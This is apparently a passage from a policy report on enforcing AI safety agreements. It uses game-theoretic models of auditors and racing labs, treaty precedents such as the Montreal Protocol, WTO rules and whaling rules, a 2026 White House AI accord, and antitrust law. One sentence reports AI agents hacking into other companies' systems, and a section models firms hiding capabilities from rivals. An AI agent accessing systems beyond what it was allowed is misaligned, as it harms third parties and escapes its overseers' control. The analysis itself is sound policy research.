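A group that hires auditors has to make sure they do their job, but paying them a bounty for each violation they catch can fail to achieve this. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) shows why. In its model, a good auditor detects 60 per cent of violations but earns 1 unit less than a bad one, which detects none. The government cannot tell them apart, but AI companies can, and the companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor. Good auditors therefore find no violations and collect no bounties, while bad auditors avoid the expense of being good. Auditors stop investing in better methods, and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

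Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor, whether or not it finds a violation, and taking the money back from any that turn out to have missed one. If the government discovers every missed violation, any payment above 1 makes good auditing worthwhile. In their simulations, which used a payment of 1.2, many auditors, though not all, chose to audit well. The effect was weaker with ten AI companies than with 50, which is a drawback for a standard aimed at a handful of frontier developers.

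The government will not discover every missed violation, however. If it finds half of them, the payment must be above 2 instead of 1, and if it finds a tenth, above 10. The penalty for auditors, like the one for developers, therefore has to grow as detection gets worse. For dangers that only show up in a rare disaster, the government may learn too late which auditors were careless. The model also assumes a government that can make companies hire auditors, and an agreement without an enforcer has no such government.

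### Punishing only those who promised

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties that apply only to developers that break a pledge to be safe. It models a two-player race in which simulated developers gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. Fernández Domingos and Han later ran a similar race with human players.

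If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, two competing developers do best by being unsafe when the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent. Above about 78 per cent, they learn to be safe without any rule. In between, both would gain from being safe, but each is tempted to race. Han and colleagues found that punishing all unsafe behaviour can also stop it where the risk is low and racing benefits both developers. With voluntary pledges, developers that want to take such risks don't sign. In much of the middle range, the successful strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge if the other developer also makes it, and punish that developer if it breaks the pledge. The results were similar when an outside institution punished violations instead.

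The 33 per cent figure is not reassuring, because the model counts only the harm a disaster does to developers. If it also counted harm to the public, safety would be worthwhile at much lower risks, and letting developers stay outside the pledge would be more dangerous.

The two-player setup also makes pledges look better than they might in a larger group. If one developer refuses to pledge, there is no agreement, and the other is free to race too. In a larger group, a developer that refused could free-ride on the rest, and penalties for broken pledges would not apply to it.

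Punishing a violator slows down the punisher too, and in the model some developers can keep their pledge but leave the punishing to others. Han and colleagues call them second-order free-riders, and they are a problem for every scheme that relies on members to punish one another. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the violator, some developers that pledged and cheated survived.

### Who has to punish

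Suppose C cheats in every period by dropping from level 1 to 0.2. E then loses 6.4 per period, D loses 2.4, and A and B lose 0.8 each. Carrying out the threat to abandon the rule would make E lose 26.2 per period and D 5.95, so both would rather put up with C's cheating. Only A and B, which never wanted the rule, would gladly carry out the threat.

A penalty that fell on C alone would avoid this problem, but somebody has to impose it. Suppose a member that imposes it loses 3, and the penalty makes C comply for one period. E would impose it alone, and D would leave it to E. If the loss were 7, no single member would impose the penalty, although C's compliance is worth 10.4 to the other four together.

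Members of an agreement could share the cost of enforcement by paying into a common budget before anyone knows who will cheat, but people do not always like to pay for one. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *State or Nature?*, let groups vote on their own system of fines and found that such systems were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost. Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, let groups choose between central fines and punishment by other members, sometimes with a 10 per cent chance that the information about a contribution was wrong. Groups strongly preferred whichever system had the better information, and errors reduced the popularity of punishment by other members more than that of central fines. This supports giving inspection and punishment to a common body, as long as its inspectors are at least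 as well informed as the developers' rivals.

If the members decide on penalties themselves, they must settle whether the accused has a vote. Under a unanimity rule, an accused member with a vote can block any penalty against it. Taking away its vote solves this if there is only one violator, but two violators can protect each other. Suppose A and B both cheat in a five-member agreement where a penalty needs a majority of those entitled to vote. If each sits out only its own case, four members vote and three must agree, so C, D and E all have to support the penalty. If A and B sit out both cases, any two of C, D and E are enough. However, the second rule gives a majority a reason to accuse its opponents shortly before an important vote.

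The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights for serious breaches of its basic values, but only after the other governments agree unanimously that a breach exists. Hungary promised to block such a finding against Poland, and Poland promised to do the same for Hungary when it later faced the procedure.

### When a penalty stands unless members reject it

Under reverse voting, a proposed penalty takes effect unless enough members vote against it. Suppose there are five members and the quota is four votes. In an ordinary vote, two members can block a penalty by voting no or not voting. In a reverse vote, four members must reject the penalty to stop it, so two supporters are enough to ensure it takes effect. Members that would rather not offend anyone no longer help the violator by doing nothing, which removes much of the second-order free-riding.

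The European Union introduced reverse voting for its budget rules after the ordinary procedure had failed. In 2003, when France and Germany were running excessive deficits, the European Commission recommended moving closer to sanctions, but the recommendation did not win the qualified majority it needed among finance ministers. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine the Commission recommends for a euro country stands unless a qualified majority of the other euro countries rejects it within ten days. The fine is normally 0.2 per cent of the country's annual output.

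The first real test of reverse voting came in 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers did not overturn it. Reverse voting had made it harder for governments to block a penalty, but it had also made the Commission responsible for starting one, and the Commission was no more willing than the governments to fine a struggling member. A later reform lowered the initial fines, partly because large ones were so hard to use.

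Under the system that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adoption required consensus. Since the WTO began in 1995, a ruling stands unless every member, including the country that won, rejects it. The same rule applies to requests for permission to retaliate, so approval is practically automatic.

But a country that wins a WTO case has to carry out the retaliation itself, usually by raising tariffs, which also hurt its own consumers. Antigua and Barbuda won the right to retaliate against the United States over restrictions on online gambling and had still not used it a decade later. The appointment of appeal judges also still requires ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until the appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019. A country that loses a case can now appeal to a body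 that cannot hear the appeal, which leaves the ruling unresolved. Reverse voting on penalties offers little protection if one member can still veto the appointment of the people who decide whether a violation took place. An AI agreement would face the same danger in appointing its inspectors.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty took effect only after 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Every country has since joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the production and consumption of the original ozone-depleting chemicals.

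Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered without a new treaty. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, unless they leave the treaty. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which applies only to countries that ratify it. The parties used the faster procedure to turn a planned 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out, with a deadline of 1996 for developed countries.

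Although the parties can outvote a country, they have always adopted these adjustments by consensus. No country has had to carry out an adjustment after losing a vote on it, so majority rule without an enforcer has not been tested here. The possibility of being outvoted may have made countries more willing to compromise, but it is impossible to tell from the record how much.

The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying outside it by restricting trade with them. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later stop exporting to them, unless those countries could show that they were meeting the limits anyway. Producers outside the treaty lost export markets, and countries without factories lost suppliers. These losses grew as more countries joined. Members also had a selfish reason to enforce the trade ban, because it kept production from moving to countries without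 limits.

Trade restrictions alone were not enough to get every country to join. China and India, which both expected their use of refrigerators to grow quickly, waited until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund is like E's payments to A and B in the example of the five developers, but it had an advantage over a payment for signing because it financed specific projects, so a country that stopped cooperating could lose later support.

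The parties used the same two tools when Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Over Russia's objections, they restricted its exports and tied financial help to reports on its progress. Russia closed its last CFC factories in 2000. Because Russia announced the problem itself, the case provides little evidence about whether the treaty can catch a country that hides a violation.

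In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol should have stopped producing by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. The countries' own reports had not shown this increase. Scientists then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of it to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. It took about six years to notice the violation, even though anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. There is no similar way to detect a skipped safety test or an insecure copy of a model's weights.

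The treaty also succeeded partly because of the chemicals involved. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes, which turned out to be cheaper than many had feared. The harm from a thinner ozone layer, including more skin cancer, was so great that the United States government estimated it would gain even by acting alone. For many countries, *g* was therefore small, so even a moderate chance of a moderate penalty could deter them. A government facing a much larger temptation might have broken the same rules.

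### The Whaling Commission

The International Whaling Commission, founded under a 1946 treaty, sets limits on whaling by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast. A country that objects to a new limit within 90 days is exempt from it, and can stay in the organisation and keep its vote.

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to suspend all commercial whaling from the mid-1980s. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Norway kept its objection, which exempted it from the suspension, so it broke no rule when it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The high voting threshold had not secured the agreement of the countries that mattered most, and the right to object meant that the majority could pass the measure without it.

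Japan withdrew its objection under pressure from outside the treaty. American law allowed the government to cut the fishing rights of countries that undermined whale conservation, and the fish Japanese boats caught in American waters were worth far more than all the whales they caught. But the United States soon reserved those fish for its own fleet, so Japan no longer had those fishing rights to lose. Japan continued to catch whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

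The worst cheating took place under much weaker limits, between the late 1940s and the 1970s, when Soviet fleets killed nearly 180,000 more whales than they reported. For most of that time, each country supplied the inspectors for its own ships. Outsiders learned the scale of the fraud only in the 1990s, when Russian scientists who had worked with the fleets published the true figures. The Soviet Union was a member throughout, but full participation did not prevent cheating when the only people who could detect it worked for the violator. Outsiders are in a similar position when AI companies test their own models.

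The Commission's record is still better than these cases suggest. Commercial whaling is far below its level in the early 1960s, when fleets killed more than 60,000 whales a year, and several species have recovered. But much of the decline in whaling came before the suspension, because there were few large whales left to catch and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil. Most of the countries that voted for the suspension had no whaling industry to give up, and some had joined only shortly before the vote.

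The ozone and whaling agreements differ in too many other ways for their outcomes to show that binding decisions, trade restrictions and a fund made the first succeed, or that the right to object ruined the second. Refrigerators still keep food cold with a substitute chemical, but a whaler that stops whaling loses its business. Almost every country wanted an intact ozone layer, while the members of the Whaling Commission disagreed about whether commercial whaling was wrong even when it was sustainable. Norway and Japan could expect to lose every vote on that question, so they lacked the reasons to accept defeat that Maggi and Morelli found in groups whose majorities change. Japan eventually left the Commission, and without the right to object both countries might have left in the 1980s.

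## The White House Accord and the pace of American AI developers

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Their promises included meeting regularly and writing safety standards together. Unlike the Whaling Commission, which had a voting rule, the accord has no procedure for adopting a standard. It also sets no penalty for breaking a promise and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

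### What the companies signed

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The first five train frontier models, while Nvidia mainly sells the chips needed to train them. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon both train large models, so participation is incomplete even among American developers. Google and Meta, which had stayed out of the Paris call, signed the accord.

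The accord fits on one page. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
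- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord leaves legislation for later. Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

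President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The text gives them few ways to do this. Each company works with its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord does not require anyone to publish the results, so xAI might never learn that Google had failed an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that differ greatly in difficulty, and a company that can tell a careful auditor from a careless one, as in *Both eyes open*, may prefer the careless one.

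A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court deciding whether a developer had been negligent might then ask why it had no outside auditor when its competitors did. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive customers, which might include one that falsely claimed to have carried out the accord. But in both cases someone must first discover the failure, and a negligence case usually cannot begin until someone has been harmed.

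### Deadlines without an overseer

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that it also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, its stated task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. This could conflict with the separate job of checking whether companies keep their promises. Trump had also mentioned a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

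The first deadlines came out of a meeting between the administration and the six companies on 3 December. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the board committees to meet.

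The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything, but the announcement did not specify what an audit must cover, who is qualified to carry one out, or what happens to a company that misses a date. Neither the White House nor the companies appear to have published a voting rule for the meetings on standards.

Without a quota, the companies will probably need everyone's agreement, since a member that dislikes a standard can ignore it. This would give Nvidia, which makes its money by selling computing power, a veto over any limit on how much of it developers use for training. If each company were 90 per cent reliable, agreement among all six would still leave only about an even chance that they all complied.

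### Two earlier sets of promises

Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

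A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. But its rivals could not tell whether it had, so the promise gave them little reason to believe it was complying.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The twelve included some that had joined the commitments after Seoul. One of them, xAI, had published only a draft. It missed its own May deadline for a final version, which it released in August.

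In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it had kept its commitments. The Seoul commitments did not name anyone to settle such disputes, and neither does the new accord.

### Why three labs race

All six companies could keep every promise in the accord and still develop AI as fast as they liked. Gan, who earlier modeled a monitored pause between two countries, examines how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule.

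The new model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides once what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI systems more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

Danger grows with capability, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Safety research reduces the danger over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level with a model that might cause a catastrophe. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes everyone safer.

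If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth three times the rest of its business. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals, who arrive together, has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three arrive at the same time.

Suppose the labs consider taking one month longer, and let *V* be the fall in the total hazard if all three do so. (The hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole period.) When they wait together, nobody's position in the race changes. Each lab only receives its profits a month later, which costs it 0.25 per cent of their value. A common rule should therefore add another month as long as

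*V* ≥ 0.25%

A lab that waits alone reduces the total hazard by only *V*/3. The other two labs benefit from this as much as it does, but it counts only its own benefit. It also loses some of its chance of winning the prize, which costs it another 2.5 per cent. It will therefore wait only if

*V*/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, or *V* ≥ 8.25%

This is 33 times the threshold for a common rule. With *N* labs, the general condition is

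*V* ≥ *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half.

Racing labs devote 50 per cent of their computing power to capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The best common rule for the labs would cut the research share to 0.06 per cent, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

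Labs can finish with such a tiny research share only because their computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, each lab has almost 2,900 times its original computing power, so 0.06 per cent is more than it started with. Gan assumes that this growth continues whatever the labs do, but a lab that had almost stopped improving its models might not earn enough to keep buying chips at that rate.

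The 18-month figure is also an assumption. Gan took it and the 75 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50 per cent on research. The model can therefore be used to infer how attractive the prize must be if labs race that fast, but it provides no independent prediction that they will.

### A rule that every lab would vote for and then break

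Gan's payoff formula can also show how each lab would vote. In the table, a lab's ordinary business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3, before allowing for delay and the risk of catastrophe.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff of the first lab | Payoff of each other lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race, with 50% on research | 75% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| The first lab alone slows to 0.06% | 57% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
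| All three slow to 0.06% | 6% | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| The first lab breaks the rule and returns to 50% | 40% | 2.24 | 0.54 |

All three labs do better under the common rule than in the race, so the rule would pass even if unanimity were required. But a lab that returned to 50 per cent while the other two kept the rule would have a 96 per cent chance of winning the prize, and its payoff would rise from 1.59 to 2.24. The labs are identical and agree on the best rule, yet each faces the same temptation to break it as C, D and E do among the five developers. Gan likewise concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep a common pace would not hold.

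A lab that slows down on its own helps its rivals more than itself. When one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two only go from 50 to 35 per cent. The lab that slowed has about a 1 per cent chance of winning the prize, while the payoff of each rival more than doubles. Gan compares the effect on safety with that of a rule that binds all three:

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same | Share of the common rule's gain |
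|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A fall from 75 to 57 per cent would still greatly benefit the public, but it would leave the lab that caused it worse off.

Rivals might even speed up. In Gan's model, they slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a lab's ordinary business. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the ratio Gan assumes. With five, the number of model developers that signed the accord, it would be 15.

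### Safety audits without a speed limit

The accord lets each lab choose its own research share, so the threshold stays at 8.25 per cent and, in the model, the labs race as fast as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by making the labs do more safety work. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent.

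The labs respond by going faster, which cancels some of the benefit. When safety research has removed much of the danger, another month of delay removes less, so each lab has less reason to wait. When 25 per cent goes to safety, the labs raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most they can. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, the labs' extra speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain.

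A drop of 21 percentage points is still slightly more than one lab would achieve by almost stopping its capability research. This is a reasonable argument for the accord if the audits lead to that much additional safety work. But the accord does not require any particular amount, and the model cannot show how well the accord's monitoring and board committees would perform.

Gan finds one arrangement besides a common rule that would slow the labs. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, nobody could get ahead, and the labs would choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they published. Gan's model also leaves out the danger that criminals or terrorists might use the published research.

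### What changes with other inputs

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and some of the results change a great deal when he varies them. (The figure of 48 months below follows from his formula for arrival dates.)

| Assumption | Racing labs: months | Racing labs: catastrophe | Common rule: months | Common rule: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 18 | 75% | 69 | 6% |
| Only a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 18 | 25% | 48 | 4% |
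| Takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed | 36 | 75% | 84 | 4% |
| Takeoff lasts 9 months at full speed | 7 | 77% | 63 | 10% |
| A head start matters half as much | 29 | 49% | 69 | 6% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 15 | 81% | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs | 28 | 53% | 69 | 6% |
| Four or five labs | 15 | 81% | 69 | 6% |

In every row the common rule is much slower than the race, but all the rows use Gan's crucial assumption that a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model by almost two thirds. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and in Gan's model neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow down. Someone who thinks researchers can make a future system safe only once they have it to study should therefore give much less weight to the figure of 69 months.

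The role of the prize is also less certain than that of the common rule. If Gan removes the contest for the prize while each lab still ignores how its caution benefits the others, 91 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. If he first makes each lab take full account of the danger from its own research, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent, but it falls to 44 per cent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

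When that chance is below about 12 per cent, labs would put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10 per cent, although the survey questions did not assume a full-speed takeoff. Lower estimates of the danger would not end the race, because they also give each lab less reason to slow down.

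### Two firms that can watch each other

In Gan's model, labs choose their research shares once and cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, and the risk grows with the firm's distance above the threshold.

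Each firm earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's improve, but both earn more when they advance equally. Pacing at the threshold therefore slows their profit growth. If their profits would grow by 4 per cent a year when both race, and the threshold rises at half their top speed, pacing cuts that growth to 2 per cent. Both firms are then better off pacing only if racing carries a risk equivalent to at least a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year.

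That both firms gain from pacing is not enough to make them do it. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk:

- At low risk, the firms race.
- At intermediate risk, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

Pacing can last without an enforcer because a firm that moves ahead endangers itself too and prompts its rival to race to catch up. A firm with a lead therefore advances only a certain distance above the threshold, then pauses until its rival or the safety research catches up. Racing can last at intermediate risk because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that pauses while its rival races gives up profit without making the world safer.

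In the intermediate range, an agreement without penalties could change the outcome by leading each firm to expect the other to pace itself, much as a vote coordinates members under unanimity in Maggi and Morelli's model. The accord could not do this in its present form because it sets no common pace for the companies to expect of one another.

Like the developers in Han and colleagues' race, these firms count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms gave some weight to the harm to society. They also find that faster progress in safety makes pacing more likely, but a race would still be possible even if safety research almost kept up with the firms' top speed.

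Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities. In an extension of the model, a capability becomes visible, and begins to earn money and cause danger, only after a delay. If the delay is six months and the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the threshold can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival notices. A one-year delay would double that lead. AI companies routinely use models internally before releasing them, so a promise to slow down would be more credible if rivals could find out about those models too. An audit could help, but only if someone outside the company learned the result.

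Gan's results suggest that firms cannot slow down by themselves, while Fudenberg and Koh's suggest that they sometimes can. Much of the difference comes from whether firms can see and respond to each other's moves. Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, and with five or more developers, each would have more rivals to watch.

### From a pause pledge to a call for a common pace

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

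The new policy resembles the leading firm's behavior in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where its lead allows it to stop and wait. But in that equilibrium, two firms that are level also hold back near the safety threshold, and Anthropic no longer promises to do so. By Gan's figures, a lab that slows alone loses almost any chance of the prize and achieves little more than a quarter of what a common rule would, which helps explain the decision. The change probably also made it harder for other companies to believe in such a pledge, because Anthropic had presented itself as unusually concerned with safety and still gave up its pledge under competition.

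On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* lists three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

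Placing evaluators inside companies may be the least dramatic of the three steps, but it addresses the problem of hidden capabilities, because those evaluators can see models that the public cannot. How much this would help the companies pace themselves depends on whether evaluators are allowed to tell anyone else what they see.

Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter, and mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, however, Meta's chief executive implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. Some critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warned that government intervention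 could mainly protect the leading companies.

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed an accord that did not mention pace. The omission does not show that their leaders were insincere about slowing down together, because the accord also had to suit Meta, Nvidia and Trump, who says that AI development cannot be held back. Public support for a joint slowdown also commits a company to little until someone proposes a specific figure. A company can sincerely want a common pace and still not intend to slow down first.

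### The law against agreeing to slow down

Companies that did agree on a number might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by five developers to delay their next models could look like an ordinary cartel agreement that reduces innovation for customers and competitive pressure on each member.

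Antitrust authorities have acted before against companies that they believed had agreed to slow a technology. In 1969, the United States Department of Justice sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court might find it important that these cases concerned technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back technology that might endanger it.

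However, American courts are suspicious of the argument that competition itself is unsafe. A society of engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a matter of principle, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than a common pace. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance that the department weighs the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. But he cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise competition concerns. The president's signature does not exempt the companies, because informal approval by officials is not a defence under the Sherman Act.

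Congress could pass an exemption, or the government could set the pace itself, in which case companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. The Defense Production Act also offers companies a defence under competition law for voluntary agreements that the government has formally approved and supervises. All three options require a government that wants AI companies to slow down.

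There are also good reasons for the law to be strict. In Gan's model, a common pace more than triples each lab's payoff, from 0.48 to 1.59, mostly because the labs are far more likely to survive. But the model doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to tell whether customers would gain or lose. A real agreement would also give leading companies a chance to keep their lead and an excuse to discuss their plans with competitors. If the danger turned out to be small, the public would have paid cartel prices for little added safety.

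### The case for leaving it to the companies

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president defended this approach at the White House, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

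There is a serious argument for this preference. AI changes so quickly that a test Congress wrote into law this year could be useless by the time it took effect. The companies also know their own systems best, including models that nobody outside has seen. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, and a regulator trying to prevent more of these would need the two developers' help. Trump added that the companies have every reason to be careful, because if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake".

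That last point is true but incomplete, because a careless company bears only part of the damage it does. This is why Gan's racing labs accept so much danger even though a catastrophe would destroy them too.

The first two points are better arguments for letting companies help write the technical details than for letting them decide whether they have passed. The more a company knows about its own risks that outsiders don't, the less they can rely on its word. A law could require an independent audit and publication of its main findings, and leave the choice of tests to a body that updates them every few months.

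Other industries have had mixed results with self-policing. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside checks or penalties. Companies with poor records may have joined because membership improved their image and required little of them.

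American nuclear power companies have a system that comes much closer to "policing each other" than anything in the accord. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded an institute whose inspection teams include staff from other companies. The institute rates every plant, and the chief executives learn one another's ratings, so a badly run company faces pressure from its peers. But the nuclear companies also depended on an insurer that took the ratings into account and a federal regulator that could close their plants, while AI companies that ignore the accord face neither.

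## The European Union's AI rules

Companies that ignore the White House Accord face no fixed penalty, but most of them also sell their models in the European Union, which can fine them a share of their worldwide revenue for breaking its AI Act. *Safer and more transparent AI*, from the Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), explains that the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have separate duties. Those with the most advanced models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers.

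In most of the cases so far, the members that voted on a rule also had to follow it. European governments and legislators voted on the EU's AI rules, but American companies bear most of the cost of the rules on advanced models.

### Voting by states and by population

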